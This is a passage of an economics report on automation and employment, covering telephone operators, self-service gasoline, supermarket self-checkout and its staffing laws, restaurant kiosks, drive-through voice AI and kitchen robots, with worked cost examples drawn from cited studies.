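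Clerk jobs in convenience stores may have replaced some of the lost attendant jobs, since stations with those stores had more self-service pumps. Some attendants may have become clerks, but the study did not follow individual workers or estimate the total change in gas station employment. Oregon later created a better opportunity to measure the effect on jobs by allowing self-service in 2018 in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022) describes a study that used this change to examine gasoline prices, and the same comparison of counties could be used to examine employment.

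### Telephone operators

In 1920, a telephone operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women held this job. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching in more than half of its network. The change was partly a shift to self-service, since callers now dialed the number themselves and a machine made the connection.

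In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company records and thousands of newspaper articles to work out when each city switched to dial telephone service. They concentrated on places with up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. Similar places could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. After a switch, the number of young women working as telephone operators in the city immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

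#### Women already working as operators

Individual operators were hard to follow because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch to link census records ten years apart, which gave them about 27,000 operators. They compared operators in cities that switched both with operators in cities that did not and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhoods.

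Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other work in the telephone industry, while older operators were especially likely to leave the workforce. Many young women of the time stopped working within a decade anyway, which limits the average effect. The loss was more serious for women who had hoped to make a career of the job.

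High turnover did not prevent this harm. As many as 40% of operators left each year, so AT&T could in principle have halved its staff in about 16 months by not replacing those who left. Preparing an exchange for dialing took longer than that, two to three years. But a manual exchange needed its operators until it switched to dialing, which took only minutes, so there was probably little room to shrink the workforce gradually.

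#### Young women who came later

Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The switch did not change their chances of having a job, because growth in other occupations made up for the lost operator jobs. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in food service, which often paid less. The limited wage records show no clear fall in young women's pay overall.

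Dialing did not raise productivity enough to explain these new jobs. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for the young women who were now available. This resembles the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks raise the demand for labor. The effect was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when the loss of operator jobs appears to have outweighed the new work.

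The period was also unusually favorable for women seeking office jobs. Demand for clerical workers was growing across the country, and more girls were finishing high school. The study adjusts for national trends, but the same loss of jobs might have done more harm in a period when offices were not hiring. The findings mainly describe white women, since AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Because the census was taken every ten years, a woman who spent two years out of work before becoming a typist would look the same in the data as one who found a job immediately.

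The first telephone operator jobs lost to dialing would not have shown up in national job counts. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, even though 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. Growth in telephone use created operator jobs in some cities while dialing eliminated them in others. By 1940, the total had fallen to 153,000, and the share of operators who were women aged 16 to 25 had dropped from more than two-thirds in 1920 to little more than a quarter.

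### Why AI may spread differently

All four technologies took many years to spread. About a third of supermarkets adopted scanners in the first decade, and self-service gasoline took 25 years to go from 8% to 80% of stations. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) dates the invention of mechanical switching to the 1880s, but dialing did not reach all of AT&T's network until 1978. Another version of the paper, *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2022), attributes the delay partly to operators' links with nearly every other part of the business, so replacing them meant changing much else too. Scanners faced a similar obstacle because they were of little use until manufacturers printed barcodes.

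Software that talks to customers faces fewer physical obstacles, because a call center can run it on existing phones and computers, and a company can introduce it in all its call centers at once. The company still has to give the software access to orders and refunds, and have people handle the cases it cannot resolve. Even so, customer service jobs fell by nearly 5% in the year to May 2025, much faster than the average yearly decline in retail sales jobs since 2015, though AI may not be the only cause. Cashiers may be replaced more slowly, because a machine that does their work usually has to be installed in each store.

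AI also affects a wider range of jobs. Each of the earlier technologies replaced a fairly narrow set of tasks, and other jobs with similar requirements kept growing. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that dialing affected a much smaller share of total employment than AI might, but they see reasons not to expect worse results today. Mechanical switching existed specifically to replace labor, whereas AI can also help workers do their jobs, and operators disappeared more abruptly than most occupations now at risk probably will. They add that the share of women's jobs threatened by dialing was similar to the share of today's workforce employed as cashiers or customer service workers.

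These are good reasons to doubt that every exposed occupation will collapse, but displaced workers could still have trouble finding other jobs. Many young women who might have become operators found secretarial work instead, but some secretarial jobs are now on the government's list of occupations exposed to AI, along with customer service. Food service, the other main alternative in the 1930s, is less exposed to software and could still employ people who cannot find call-center jobs, though often at lower pay.

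## Self-checkout in shops: store records and workers' reports

According to Moradi and colleagues, the share of American supermarkets with self-checkout rose from 6% in 1999 to 38% in 2003. By one industry measure they cite, 96% of grocery stores now offer it, but only 29% of grocery transactions go through the machines. The *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*, by Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, covers 39 retailers in the United States and ten other countries. In stores that had self-checkout, customers used it for a larger share of transactions, 54%.

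BLS expects cashier jobs to decline, partly because of self-checkout. But researchers know much less about how many cashiers the machines have replaced than about how the machines change the remaining work and how much merchandise stores lose.

### The work that stays with staff

At a typical self-checkout, the customer scans, bags and pays. An employee still has to check the age of anyone buying alcohol, cancel items scanned by mistake, clear false alarms and watch for theft. Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 states, all of whom had worked at both self-checkout and ordinary lanes.

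One former self-checkout attendant recalled watching six or seven customers at once, while a cashier serves one at a time. A worker at a big-box store described running between machines to check IDs and enter discounts while other customers waited. At quiet times, attendants could stand idle for long stretches. Some liked the variety, while others preferred the steadier pace of an ordinary lane.

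Attendants usually met customers after something had gone wrong. At one grocery store, the machine could halt a sale because a shopper had moved a bag on the scale, and shoppers were sometimes angry before the attendant reached them. Attendants also had to confront people who hadn't scanned everything, which could lead to abuse. Many attendants tried to avoid conflict by blaming the machine, or by offering extra help as a polite way to watch the customer.

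Working the ordinary lanes became harder too. Shoppers with a few items moved to the machines, leaving cashiers with the full carts. Some cashiers had nobody to help with bagging, and their managers timed them. After a store adds self-checkout, a cashier who serves fewer customers per hour may therefore be working just as hard as before.

### What theft and mistakes cost

Hopkins found that losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after stores introduced self-checkout. The figure includes honest mistakes as well as theft.

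| Type of loss | Share of transactions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customer fails to scan an item | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 |
| Customer selects the wrong product | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 |
| Customer leaves without paying for anything | Much rarer | €88 |

Suppose a store sells $30 million of goods a year and loses 1.5% of that, or $450,000, before it installs the machines. A 22% increase in losses would cost it $99,000 a year, about the pay of three full-time cashiers. The store would have to save more than that in wages before it began to recover the cost of the equipment.

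Stores with self-checkout also had 33% higher losses than stores without it, according to The Grocer, a British trade magazine. That comparison is less informative, since retailers may put the machines in busy stores that would lose more anyway. But according to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026), losses tended to rise as customers put a larger share of transactions through the machines, which suggests that the machines themselves contribute.

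Retailers can't reliably tell theft from error. Their estimates of the share of losses due to theft ranged from 6% to 80%. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss, the group that commissioned the report, told The Grocer that ordinary people making everyday mistakes cause most of the loss, but the estimates vary too widely to support much confidence in that claim. More than 80% of customers corrected themselves when a screen prompted them to check or rescan an item, though a thief who realizes they have been detected might do the same.

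Stores can reduce the losses without knowing whether they are deliberate. After one retailer installed exit gates, 28% fewer customers left without paying. Screens that show customers a video of themselves reduced losses by 12%, and technology that detects missed scans reduced them by 9%.

By 2024, Walmart, Target and Dollar General had cut back on self-checkout, often citing theft and other losses, according to Moradi and colleagues. Eom and Schneider (2024), in *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, also include Safeway and report that the retailers' main stated reason was customer satisfaction. This could increase demand for cashiers, but neither source reports how many jobs or hours returned.

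### How many machines one attendant can watch

Managers can also deter theft by having each attendant watch fewer machines, but this offsets some of the savings on wages. Andrews interviewed fifteen managers at a unionized supermarket chain in the Northeast for *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*. One manager assigned an employee to every four machines, partly because customers could weigh shrimp but enter the code for bananas.

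In Aaronson and Phelan's model, an hour of machine work costs *r* + *w*/*C*, the machine's own cost plus an attendant's wage divided by the number of machines watched. If customers' missed scans add *l* an hour, the machine becomes cheaper than a cashier when the wage is above

*w* = (*r* + *l*) / (1 − 1/*C*).

The earlier example set *r* at $12. If the machine handles 30 customers for each hour of cashier work it replaces, Hopkins's figures imply that missed scans cost the store about $0.90 to $4.20 an hour. The table shows the wage above which the store would save money by using machines.

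| Machines per attendant | No missed scans | Missed scans in 1% of transactions | Missed scans in 4.8% of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $18.00 | $19.30 | $24.30 |
| 4 | $16.00 | $17.20 | $21.60 |
| 8 | $13.70 | $14.70 | $18.50 |

A store that goes from four to eight machines per attendant saves money if missed scans stay at 1%. If weaker supervision lets them rise to 4.8%, the store ends up worse off than before. The table overstates the extra cost in one way, because cashiers miss items too, but it also leaves out customers who walk off without paying.

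### Laws that set staffing levels

Some governments now set minimum staffing levels for self-checkout. Long Beach, California, has required grocery stores and drugstores to have one employee for every three machines since September 2025. Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in California, brought in nearly identical rules in 2026 (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026, *From Long Beach to Providence*). Stores must also keep at least one staffed lane open and limit self-checkout purchases to 15 items.

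Long Beach also bars customers from using self-checkout for products that require ID or have certain anti-theft devices, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. That removes some of the interruptions attendants described, but cashiers have to handle more of these purchases.

The Rhode Island General Assembly passed the first statewide self-checkout law, the *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies only to grocery stores. It requires one staffed lane for every three self-checkouts in use, except before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m. and during emergencies or severe weather. An employee who monitors self-checkout can't have other duties at the same time.

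The two approaches require different mixes of staff. A Long Beach store with 12 machines in use needs at least four attendants and one cashier. A Rhode Island store with the same number in use needs four cashiers, plus a separate attendant if it wants anyone to watch the machines. In both places, a store can comply by switching off machines instead of adding staff.

Rhode Island's fines may be too low to change much by themselves. A first violation brings a warning, and later ones cost the store four hours of its highest-paid clerk's wages per day, up to $500. At $20 an hour, the fine is $80 a day, while staffing another lane from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. would cost $240. A store that still doesn't comply 30 days after notice also violates the state's law against deceptive trade practices, which could make delay more expensive. The California cities' rules allow penalties of up to $1,000 per employee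 per day.

The United Food and Commercial Workers, a union that represents many grocery workers, has campaigned for these rules. Similar bills were pending in Massachusetts, Ohio and New York City in mid-2026, while bills in Connecticut and Washington had died. California's statewide bill had been waiting in an Assembly committee since August 2025, when the committee postponed a hearing, according to LegiScan's *CA SB442* (2025).

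### Understaffing and abusive customers

Supporters of staffing rules can cite evidence from the Shift Project, which surveys hourly workers at large retail and food companies. Eom and Schneider analyzed answers from more than 14,000 workers at 135 companies.

| Workers who say there are too few staff to get the work done | Stores without self-checkout | Stores with self-checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 23% | 29% |
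| Always or often | 52% | 61% |

These figures adjust for differences in workers' age, education, pay, scheduling and other characteristics, but the listed adjustments don't include the employer, which may matter more. The share of workers who said their store was always understaffed ranged from 3% at Trader Joe's to 47% at CVS, a far larger gap than between stores with and without self-checkout. Chains that keep staffing low may also be more likely to install self-checkout, and some managers may install it because they can't fill cashier jobs. The Shift Project recruits through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which could attract people with complaints, but this would bias the comparison only if it affected the two kinds of store differently.

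A quarter of workers in stores that were always understaffed said that customers often or always bullied them, compared with 11% of other workers. Workers in stores with self-checkout were 12% more likely to report frequent bullying than workers in stores without it.

Understaffing can explain only part of that difference. The share of workers in always-understaffed stores is 6 percentage points higher with self-checkout, and those workers are 14 points more likely to face frequent bullying. Multiplied together, these figures imply an increase in frequent bullying of less than one percentage point. The interviews by Moradi and colleagues suggest a more direct cause, since attendants have to deal with customers who have just been frustrated by the machine or whom they suspect of stealing.

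In the Shift Project's survey, 58% of grocery store workers and 30% of workers across all the companies reported self-checkout. Far fewer reported technology for counting inventory or stocking shelves.

### When the machine only takes payment

In some Asian supermarkets, a cashier scans and packs the goods, and the customer then pays at an automated kiosk. *Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2022) reports a test of this arrangement at four stores of a Singapore chain, while the stores temporarily had both this kind of checkout and the conventional kind. Cashiers rotated between the two over 38 days, so Gong and Png could compare each cashier's speed at both.

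Cashiers scanned items over 10% faster when they didn't have to collect payment, and the slowest cashiers improved most. Gong and Png think switching between scanning and collecting payment, or drawing on the same limited attention for both, makes each task more tiring. At ordinary counters, cashiers who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment, which fits that explanation. Customers could choose their counter, so differences between shoppers may account for some of the gain, although the researchers found no strong evidence of this.

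The payment kiosk relieves cashiers of a stressful task without giving them a crowd of customers to supervise. The chain introduced it in 2015 partly to attract local workers, after Singapore restricted the supply of foreign ones. But the store may also need fewer cashiers. Suppose a customer takes 120 seconds at an ordinary counter, 80 for scanning and packing and 40 for payment. If a kiosk handles payment and the cashier scans and packs 10% faster, each customer takes only 73 seconds of the cashier's time. The store can then serve the same number of customers with 39% fewer cashier hours.

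Most of that hypothetical saving comes from removing the payment task rather than from faster scanning. Gong and Png argue that higher productivity in the remaining task, scanning, could increase the demand for labor, but grocery sales are unlikely to rise enough to have that effect. Their experiment measured scanning speed and does not show what happened to employment.

### Stores without a checkout

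Amazon tried to remove the checkout altogether with a system called Just Walk Out. At its Go convenience stores, cameras and sensors tracked what shoppers took, and Amazon charged them when they left. The stores still employed people to stock shelves and answer questions.

Moradi and colleagues cite a 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that about 1,000 people in India had to review roughly 70% of the transactions in Amazon's system in 2022. Amazon denied that people watched shoppers remotely and said the staff in India labeled data to train the system. If The Information was right, some of the checkout work had moved abroad, where American job counts would not include it.

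Amazon had already replaced Just Walk Out with smart shopping carts in most of its larger Fresh supermarkets (*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*). In January 2026, it announced that it would close its last 15 Go stores and 57 Fresh stores (Fortune, 2026). Most were due to close by February 1, but California stores would stay open longer to meet state requirements (VendingMarketWatch, *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*).

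Amazon said it closed the stores because they lacked "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". Most Fresh stores had already stopped using the technology, so their closure is little evidence that it failed. Amazon still sells the system to other companies, which use it in more than 360 locations, including a hospital cafeteria where Amazon says waits fell from 25 minutes to 3. Cafeterias and sports arenas sell a small range of products to crowds in a hurry, so shorter lines matter more there than in a quiet supermarket. The system is the most ambitious attempt to remove cashiers from grocery shopping, but so far it has not spread to ordinary supermarkets.

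### How many cashiers has self-checkout replaced?

The best direct evidence is a small study in South Korea, *From Human Cashiers to Machine*. Kim, Kwon and colleagues used daily sales records from 20 stores of an office-supply chain between January 2021 and May 2023. Three stores introduced self-checkout during that time, and the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare them with the 17 that did not.

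| Measure at staffed tills | Estimated change after self-checkout |
|---|---|
| Transactions | −15.9% |
| Average value of a purchase | +7.4% |
| Cashiers serving customers that day | −4.1% |
| Transactions per cashier | −9.9% |

Small purchases probably moved to the machines, leaving cashiers with fewer but larger ones, much as the American cashiers described. The number of cashiers fell by 4.1%, much less than the number of transactions. These stores averaged only 2.6 cashiers a day, so the fall amounts to one fewer cashier about one day in nine. A store with two or three people at the tills may be unable to cut one without leaving customers waiting.

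Even that estimate depends on how the stores are matched. The fall disappeared when Kim and colleagues matched the adopting stores one-to-one with similar ones, and was about 3% with looser matching. The study has thousands of daily records but only three stores with machines, so a single manager's staffing decisions could affect the result. It also counts people who used a till, not people on the payroll, so a cashier who moved to stocking shelves or watching the machines would disappear from the count without losing a job. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in cashiers in one passage and as stable staffing in another.

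The American evidence is weaker. In an undergraduate thesis, *Is the Cashier Industry Checked Out?*, Sheil (2025) compared states and found that cashier employment tended to be lower where self-checkout had grown, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The managers Andrews interviewed said they scheduled as many hours as before, and one would have hired twenty more cashiers immediately. But the chain's union contract limited how it could use technology, and its starting pay of $6.60 an hour made hiring difficult. A chain with plenty of applicants and no union might have cut staffing more.

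Andrews also noted that grocery employment fell during recessions and recovered afterward. That doesn't look like machines steadily replacing workers, though growth in other store jobs could have hidden a fall in the number of cashiers.

Interviews with current cashiers can't fill the gap, because they leave out most people who lost their jobs. Only two of the 22 people Moradi and colleagues interviewed no longer worked as cashiers. A manager at a health-food chain said that his store cut its checkout budget after self-checkout arrived, but that nobody lost hours because the store had never found enough people to use the whole budget. The machines eliminated vacancies there, which affected job seekers rather than existing staff.

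A stronger study would follow payroll records from hundreds of stores that installed self-checkout at different times, with separate figures for cashiers' hours, departures and new hires. The records would also need to cover other jobs in the store, to show whether cashiers moved to them. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the machines from the effects of anything else that changed when a store bought them. For example, the manager of a small convenience store on a military base told Moradi and colleagues that one of the store's three employees retired and management agreed to replace her. Then the pandemic reduced sales, and the store instead got a self-checkout machine, which the general manager jokingly called the third employee.

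## Ordering kiosks, voice AI and robots in restaurants

A kiosk can do the job of the person who takes orders in a restaurant, but most of the work starts with the order, unlike at a supermarket checkout, where the customer only has to pay for finished goods. Somebody still has to cook the food, assemble it and hand it over. If customers buy more at a kiosk than at the counter, the kitchen has more to do.

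| Task | Machines that do part of it | Work left to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Kiosks, phone apps, voice AI at the drive-through | Counter orders, anything the machine misunderstands |
| Payment | Kiosks and apps, including some kiosks that take cash | Payment at the drive-through window, most cash |
| Cooking | Robotic fryers in a few restaurants | Nearly all cooking |
| Assembly | Bowl-filling machines at some salad restaurants | Nearly all burgers, tacos and sandwiches |
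| Handing over | Conveyors and bag scales, mostly in trials | Nearly all of it |
| Cleaning | Dishwashers | Tables, floors, grills and fryers |

Ordering and payment are far more automated than other restaurant work. McDonald's has more than 130,000 kiosks worldwide, according to *Deception by Design* (2026). Kell (2026) reports in *How KFC and Taco Bell's top technologist is embracing AI and automation* that Yum Brands, which owns KFC, Taco Bell and Pizza Hut, has put kiosks in about two-thirds of its restaurants. By contrast, *McDonald's Tests Its First Automated Restaurant* (McGraw Hill, 2023) describes a conveyor that passed orders to customers at a single test site, where people still cooked the food.

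### Larger orders at kiosks

Widdecke and Gedenk (2019), in *The Effect of Order Kiosks on Purchase Behavior*, found that customers at a fast-food restaurant spent 13% more at a kiosk than at the counter, after matching kiosk orders with counter orders that were about as likely to have been placed at a kiosk. Without matching, the comparison can mislead, because a family with a long order may be more likely to use a kiosk than someone buying a coffee. Matching can't adjust for differences missing from the records, such as how hungry customers were.

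The same researchers, with Cord Otten, later found similar results. *Human or machine* (University of Hamburg, 2023) describes two studies at a fast-food company, one using sales records from 20 restaurants, in which kiosk customers spent 14% and 16% more. The researchers suggest that customers spend more because the screen always offers extras, while a busy employee may forget, and because they feel less embarrassed about ordering unhealthy food. Kiosk orders contained 32% more sugar.

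Industry figures are in the same range. The research firm Technomic found that kiosk orders were 8% larger at quick-service restaurants and 15% larger at fast-casual ones, according to Yahoo Finance's *Why Ordering Food at a Kiosk Can Be Smooth, Easy*. Shake Shack told investors that its kiosk orders were larger by "a high teens percentage", Restaurant Dive reports. Grubbrr, which sells kiosks, claims that kiosk orders are 12% to 22% larger. Shake Shack's and Grubbrr's figures may include customers who would have placed a large order anyway.

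The effect may also be weaker when a restaurant is busy. In a study that Temple University (2024) describes, kiosk customers felt more stress and ordered less food when a line formed behind them.

### Where the cashiers' hours go

Chains mostly say they move cashiers to other work. Meyersohn's *McDonald's touchscreen kiosks were feared as job killers. Instead, something surprising happened* reported in 2024 that McDonald's was reassigning cashiers even where kiosks could take cash. Some became "guest experience leads", who help customers use the machines. Shake Shack's chief executive said kiosks shifted employees to the dining area and the kitchen. BurgerFi also moved cashiers to the dining room, according to *At BurgerFi, self-service kiosks are boosting check size—and tips* in Restaurant Business.

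Dave's Hot Chicken tested kiosks in California in response to the state's $20 fast-food minimum wage and found no significant labor savings, Restaurant Dive reports. Even the chief executive of the kiosk maker Grubbrr, who had an interest in promising savings, said that kiosks mainly reallocated labor.

Larger orders can explain only part of this. Suppose a restaurant spends 20% of its labor hours on ordering and payment and 50% on cooking and assembly, and kiosks handle half of the orders. That saves 10% of all hours. If the kiosk orders are 13% larger, the kitchen makes about 6.5% more food, which adds roughly 3% to total hours. The extra kitchen work offsets about a third of the saving, and the restaurant must move the remaining hours to other tasks or cut them.

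RJ Hottovy, an analyst at the data firm Placer.ai, told Meyersohn that restaurants often use the labor saved by kiosks to handle delivery and mobile orders. If so, without kiosks they would have needed to hire more people for the same work. Kiosks could then reduce the number of jobs even in a restaurant that never cut its staff.

Kiosks can also increase staffing by attracting customers. *Omnichannel Service Operations with Online and Offline Self-Order Technologies* presents a mathematical model in which self-ordering makes waiting less burdensome for customers, which raises demand. Some firms in the model should then employ more people, including some with high labor costs. The model does not estimate how often this happens.

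Broader data show that restaurants now need fewer employees for the same sales. Chicago Booth's *Is Your Take-Out Order Making Fast-Food Restaurants More Productive?* describes research by Goolsbee, Syverson and their co-authors, who found that inflation-adjusted sales per restaurant employee rose to 15% above their pre-pandemic level by early 2021 and stayed high. At that level, the same sales require about 13% fewer employees. The researchers link the change to visits of ten minutes or less, which rose from about half of fast-food visits to about 60%. Takeout customers leave no table to clear. Kiosks may have contributed, but they spread gradually, while productivity jumped within about a year.

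### How voice ordering works

Voice AI is meant to take orders from drive-through customers, who can't use indoor kiosks from their cars. The drive-through brings in 70% of McDonald's American sales, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. A microphone at the speaker post picks up the customer's words, and software filters out road noise, identifies the menu items, confirms the order and sends it to the kitchen. An employee with a headset can take over if the conversation goes wrong.

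Sellers usually quote two measures, completion rate and accuracy. The completion rate is the share of orders that the software finishes without an employee's help, including any it gets wrong. Accuracy is the share of orders that it records correctly.

McDonald's began testing voice ordering in 2021 and worked on it with IBM. Sataua (2026), in *Who’s taking your fast food order?*, reports that the test reached more than 100 restaurants and drew attention for videos of botched orders before McDonald's ended it in 2024. The company's new assistant, Archy, takes orders in English and Spanish. It is part of ArchIQ, a larger Google-backed system that also tracks stock and weighs bags before they leave the window. McDonald's plans to start installing ArchIQ across its American restaurants in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

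Taco Bell has gone further, working with the software company Omilia since 2023. Its parent company, Yum, developed another system with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025. Restaurant Dive reports that Yum slowed its rollout that year after customers complained and pranksters placed orders such as one for 18,000 cups of water.

Most of the performance claims come from companies with something to sell:

| Chain | Use of voice AI in 2026 | Claim | Who makes it |
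|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | Five test restaurants in June | More than 90% accurate | The chain |
| Taco Bell | More than 890 drive-throughs in 38 states | Higher employee retention | The seller, Omilia, and the chain's owner, Yum |
| Checkers and Rally's | 1.1 million orders a month | Orders needing an employee's help have halved since January | The chain |
| Chick-fil-A | None | Customers value a human welcome | The chain |

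The Checkers and Rally's figures come from PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). The chain plans to have voice AI at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. Its earlier experience is a reason for caution about completion rates. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in 2023, contract workers in the Philippines were handling orders that customers at Checkers and Carl's Jr. thought the AI was taking.

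Chick-fil-A's chief executive, Andrew Cathy, has ruled out AI order-takers because he considers hospitality too important, though the company is exploring AI behind the scenes. Its employees often take orders on tablets as they walk along the line of cars. In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), the chain had the longest average visit of 13 chains, at 7 minutes 6 seconds, yet 98% of its customers were satisfied.

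### What mystery shoppers found

The best outside test of voice ordering comes from Intouch Insight, a company that sends people to pose as restaurant customers. In June and July 2026, its shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The software took at least part of the order on 92 visits and handled 77 orders from beginning to end, which is 84% of the orders it started and 64% of all visits.

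Orders were correct on 90.8% of the visits, up from 82.5% at AI locations a year earlier. The figure was 89.3% across all the restaurants in the main study, most of which didn't have voice AI. These figures include kitchen mistakes, so they aren't directly comparable with McDonald's claim for Archy, but they suggest that voice AI no longer makes the final order less accurate than usual.

The software didn't make the drive-through faster. Visits averaged 5 minutes 14 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same chains in the main study. Nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat something. But shoppers heard a suggestion to buy more on 79.2% of visits, about 20 percentage points more often than in the comparison group. Yum says it introduced voice ordering partly to increase order sizes, so the technology can be worth buying even if it saves no labor.

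Another account of mystery shops at the same three chains is less favorable. According to *QSR Magazine* figures cited by PYMNTS, 40% of AI orders were completed without an employee's intervention, double the previous year's rate. The two reports may define intervention differently. Performance also varies between systems. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* reports that in a 2025 Intouch study, employees stepped in on 3% of AI orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's.

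### Hours saved by automating order-taking

Hi Auto (2025), which supplies the Bojangles system, says that its software completes 100 million orders a year at nearly 1,000 restaurants, or about 275 a day at each. If a restaurant takes that many drive-through orders and each requires 45 seconds of conversation, employees would spend about 3.4 hours a day taking orders without the software. How much of that time the software saves depends on how many orders it completes, assuming that the others take as long as before.

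| Share of orders completed by software | Hours saved per day | Wages saved per year at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | $7,500 |
| 64% | 2.2 | $12,000 |
| 93% | 3.2 | $17,500 |

The first two rates come from the mystery shops, and the third is Hi Auto's own figure. TechBullion repeats a claim that Hi Auto's system can save three to eight labor hours per restaurant per day. The example is consistent with three hours, but saving eight would require conversations of almost two minutes or a restaurant two and a half times as busy.

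The theoretical time savings are also hard to turn into fewer scheduled hours. If the software completes every order, it frees 45 minutes of staff time each hour at 60 cars an hour, and the manager may be able to run the shift with one fewer person. At ten cars an hour, it frees less than eight minutes, in pieces too short to cut from the schedule. Order-takers often fill drinks or handle payments while they listen, so the software may partly make their work easier rather than reduce their hours.

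### Cutting hours without layoffs

Restaurant workers quit so often that employers can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. In August 2026, 3.5% of workers in accommodation and food services quit, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quits rate 3.5 percent in accommodation and food services, August 2026* (2026). That was the highest rate of any American industry. At that pace, quits over a year would equal about 42% of the workforce, not counting workers who are fired or leave for other reasons.

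In the example, a completion rate of 93% saves about 22 hours a week. Restaurant employees work about 25 hours a week on average, according to Chicago Booth, so the saving is a little less than one typical job. A restaurant with 30 employees would expect about one to quit each month, so the manager could take the whole saving within weeks by not replacing that person. If 890 restaurants did the same, 890 part-time jobs would disappear without layoffs.

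Managers can also cut jobs gradually, because voice AI can take some orders while employees handle the rest. AT&T, by contrast, had to keep its operators until the day a city switched to dialing. As with cashiers, gradual cuts mainly affect applicants, who find fewer openings.

PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that a Yum executive said voice ordering raises retention by making the job easier. This is plausible, since taking orders over a headset during the dinner rush is among the hardest jobs in the restaurant. But Omilia's announcement gives no turnover figures, and better-run restaurants may have adopted the software first.

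Hiring less can also reduce turnover by itself. New employees are usually the most likely to quit, so a restaurant that stops replacing people soon has a workforce that is less likely to leave, even if the work is no more pleasant. Higher pay is another possible explanation. Dube found that after California introduced its $20 minimum wage, departures fell mainly among the large employers that the law covered. A fair comparison of restaurants with and without voice AI would have to account for local wages.

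### Kitchen machines

Robots that handle food have spread much more slowly than ordering machines. The best-known is Flippy, a robotic arm made by Miso Robotics. It began flipping burgers at a CaliBurger restaurant in Pasadena, California, in March 2018, but the restaurant soon took it off the line because the people working beside it needed training to keep up. Miso then concentrated on frying, where the arm only has to lower and lift baskets. White Castle began testing the fryer version in 2020 and announced in 2022 that it would put Flippy in 100 more restaurants.

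Miso charged about $3,000 a month at the time, enough to pay for 200 hours of work at $15 an hour, or between six and seven hours a day. A machine that only fries must save that much work to cover its fee through labor savings alone, and someone still has to load and clean it. The rollout was slow, and in January 2025 Miso released a smaller version that it said was quicker to install.

The salad chain Sweetgreen had more success with assembly. At its first automated restaurant, which opened in Naperville, Illinois, in 2023, a machine drops ingredients into bowls as they move along a conveyor. Employees still chop and cook the ingredients and finish the bowls. Sweetgreen told investors that each machine cost $450,000 to $550,000 and reduced labor costs by about 7% of sales. A restaurant with annual sales of $2.8 million would therefore save about $196,000 a year and recover the cost of a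 $500,000 machine in just over two and a half years, ignoring maintenance.

Even so, Sweetgreen agreed in November 2025 to sell its machine-making business to Wonder, a food delivery company, for about $186 million. It kept the right to use the machines. Sweetgreen needed cash after weak sales, so the sale doesn't show that the machines had failed.

Zume, a California pizza company, used robots to spread sauce and load ovens while people added the toppings. It raised $375 million from the investor SoftBank in 2018, but stopped making pizza in January 2020 and closed in 2023.

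How useful a kitchen robot is depends as much on the menu as on the machine. A robot can drop salad ingredients into a bowl in almost any arrangement, but it has to stack a burger's layers in order and wrap them. Jim Dausch, Yum's technology chief, told Kell that no single use of robots had yet proved worth pursuing. Yum's franchisees, who run its restaurants, resist equipment that doesn't clearly pay for itself.

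Software has changed kitchens more than robots have. At Pizza Hut, a program now tells cooks to wait until a driver is likely to be available, so finished pizzas don't cool. In 500 American restaurants, Burger King is testing headsets that recite recipes to employees and track how friendly they are to customers (Durbin 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). These tools leave the cooking to people. They may make the job easier to learn, as barcodes did for cashiers, but they also monitor workers more closely.

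### General-purpose robots

A robot that could fry, assemble food and mop would avoid the main weakness of single-task machines, which sit unused when that task isn't needed. Robots had made progress toward this by late 2026. In November, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

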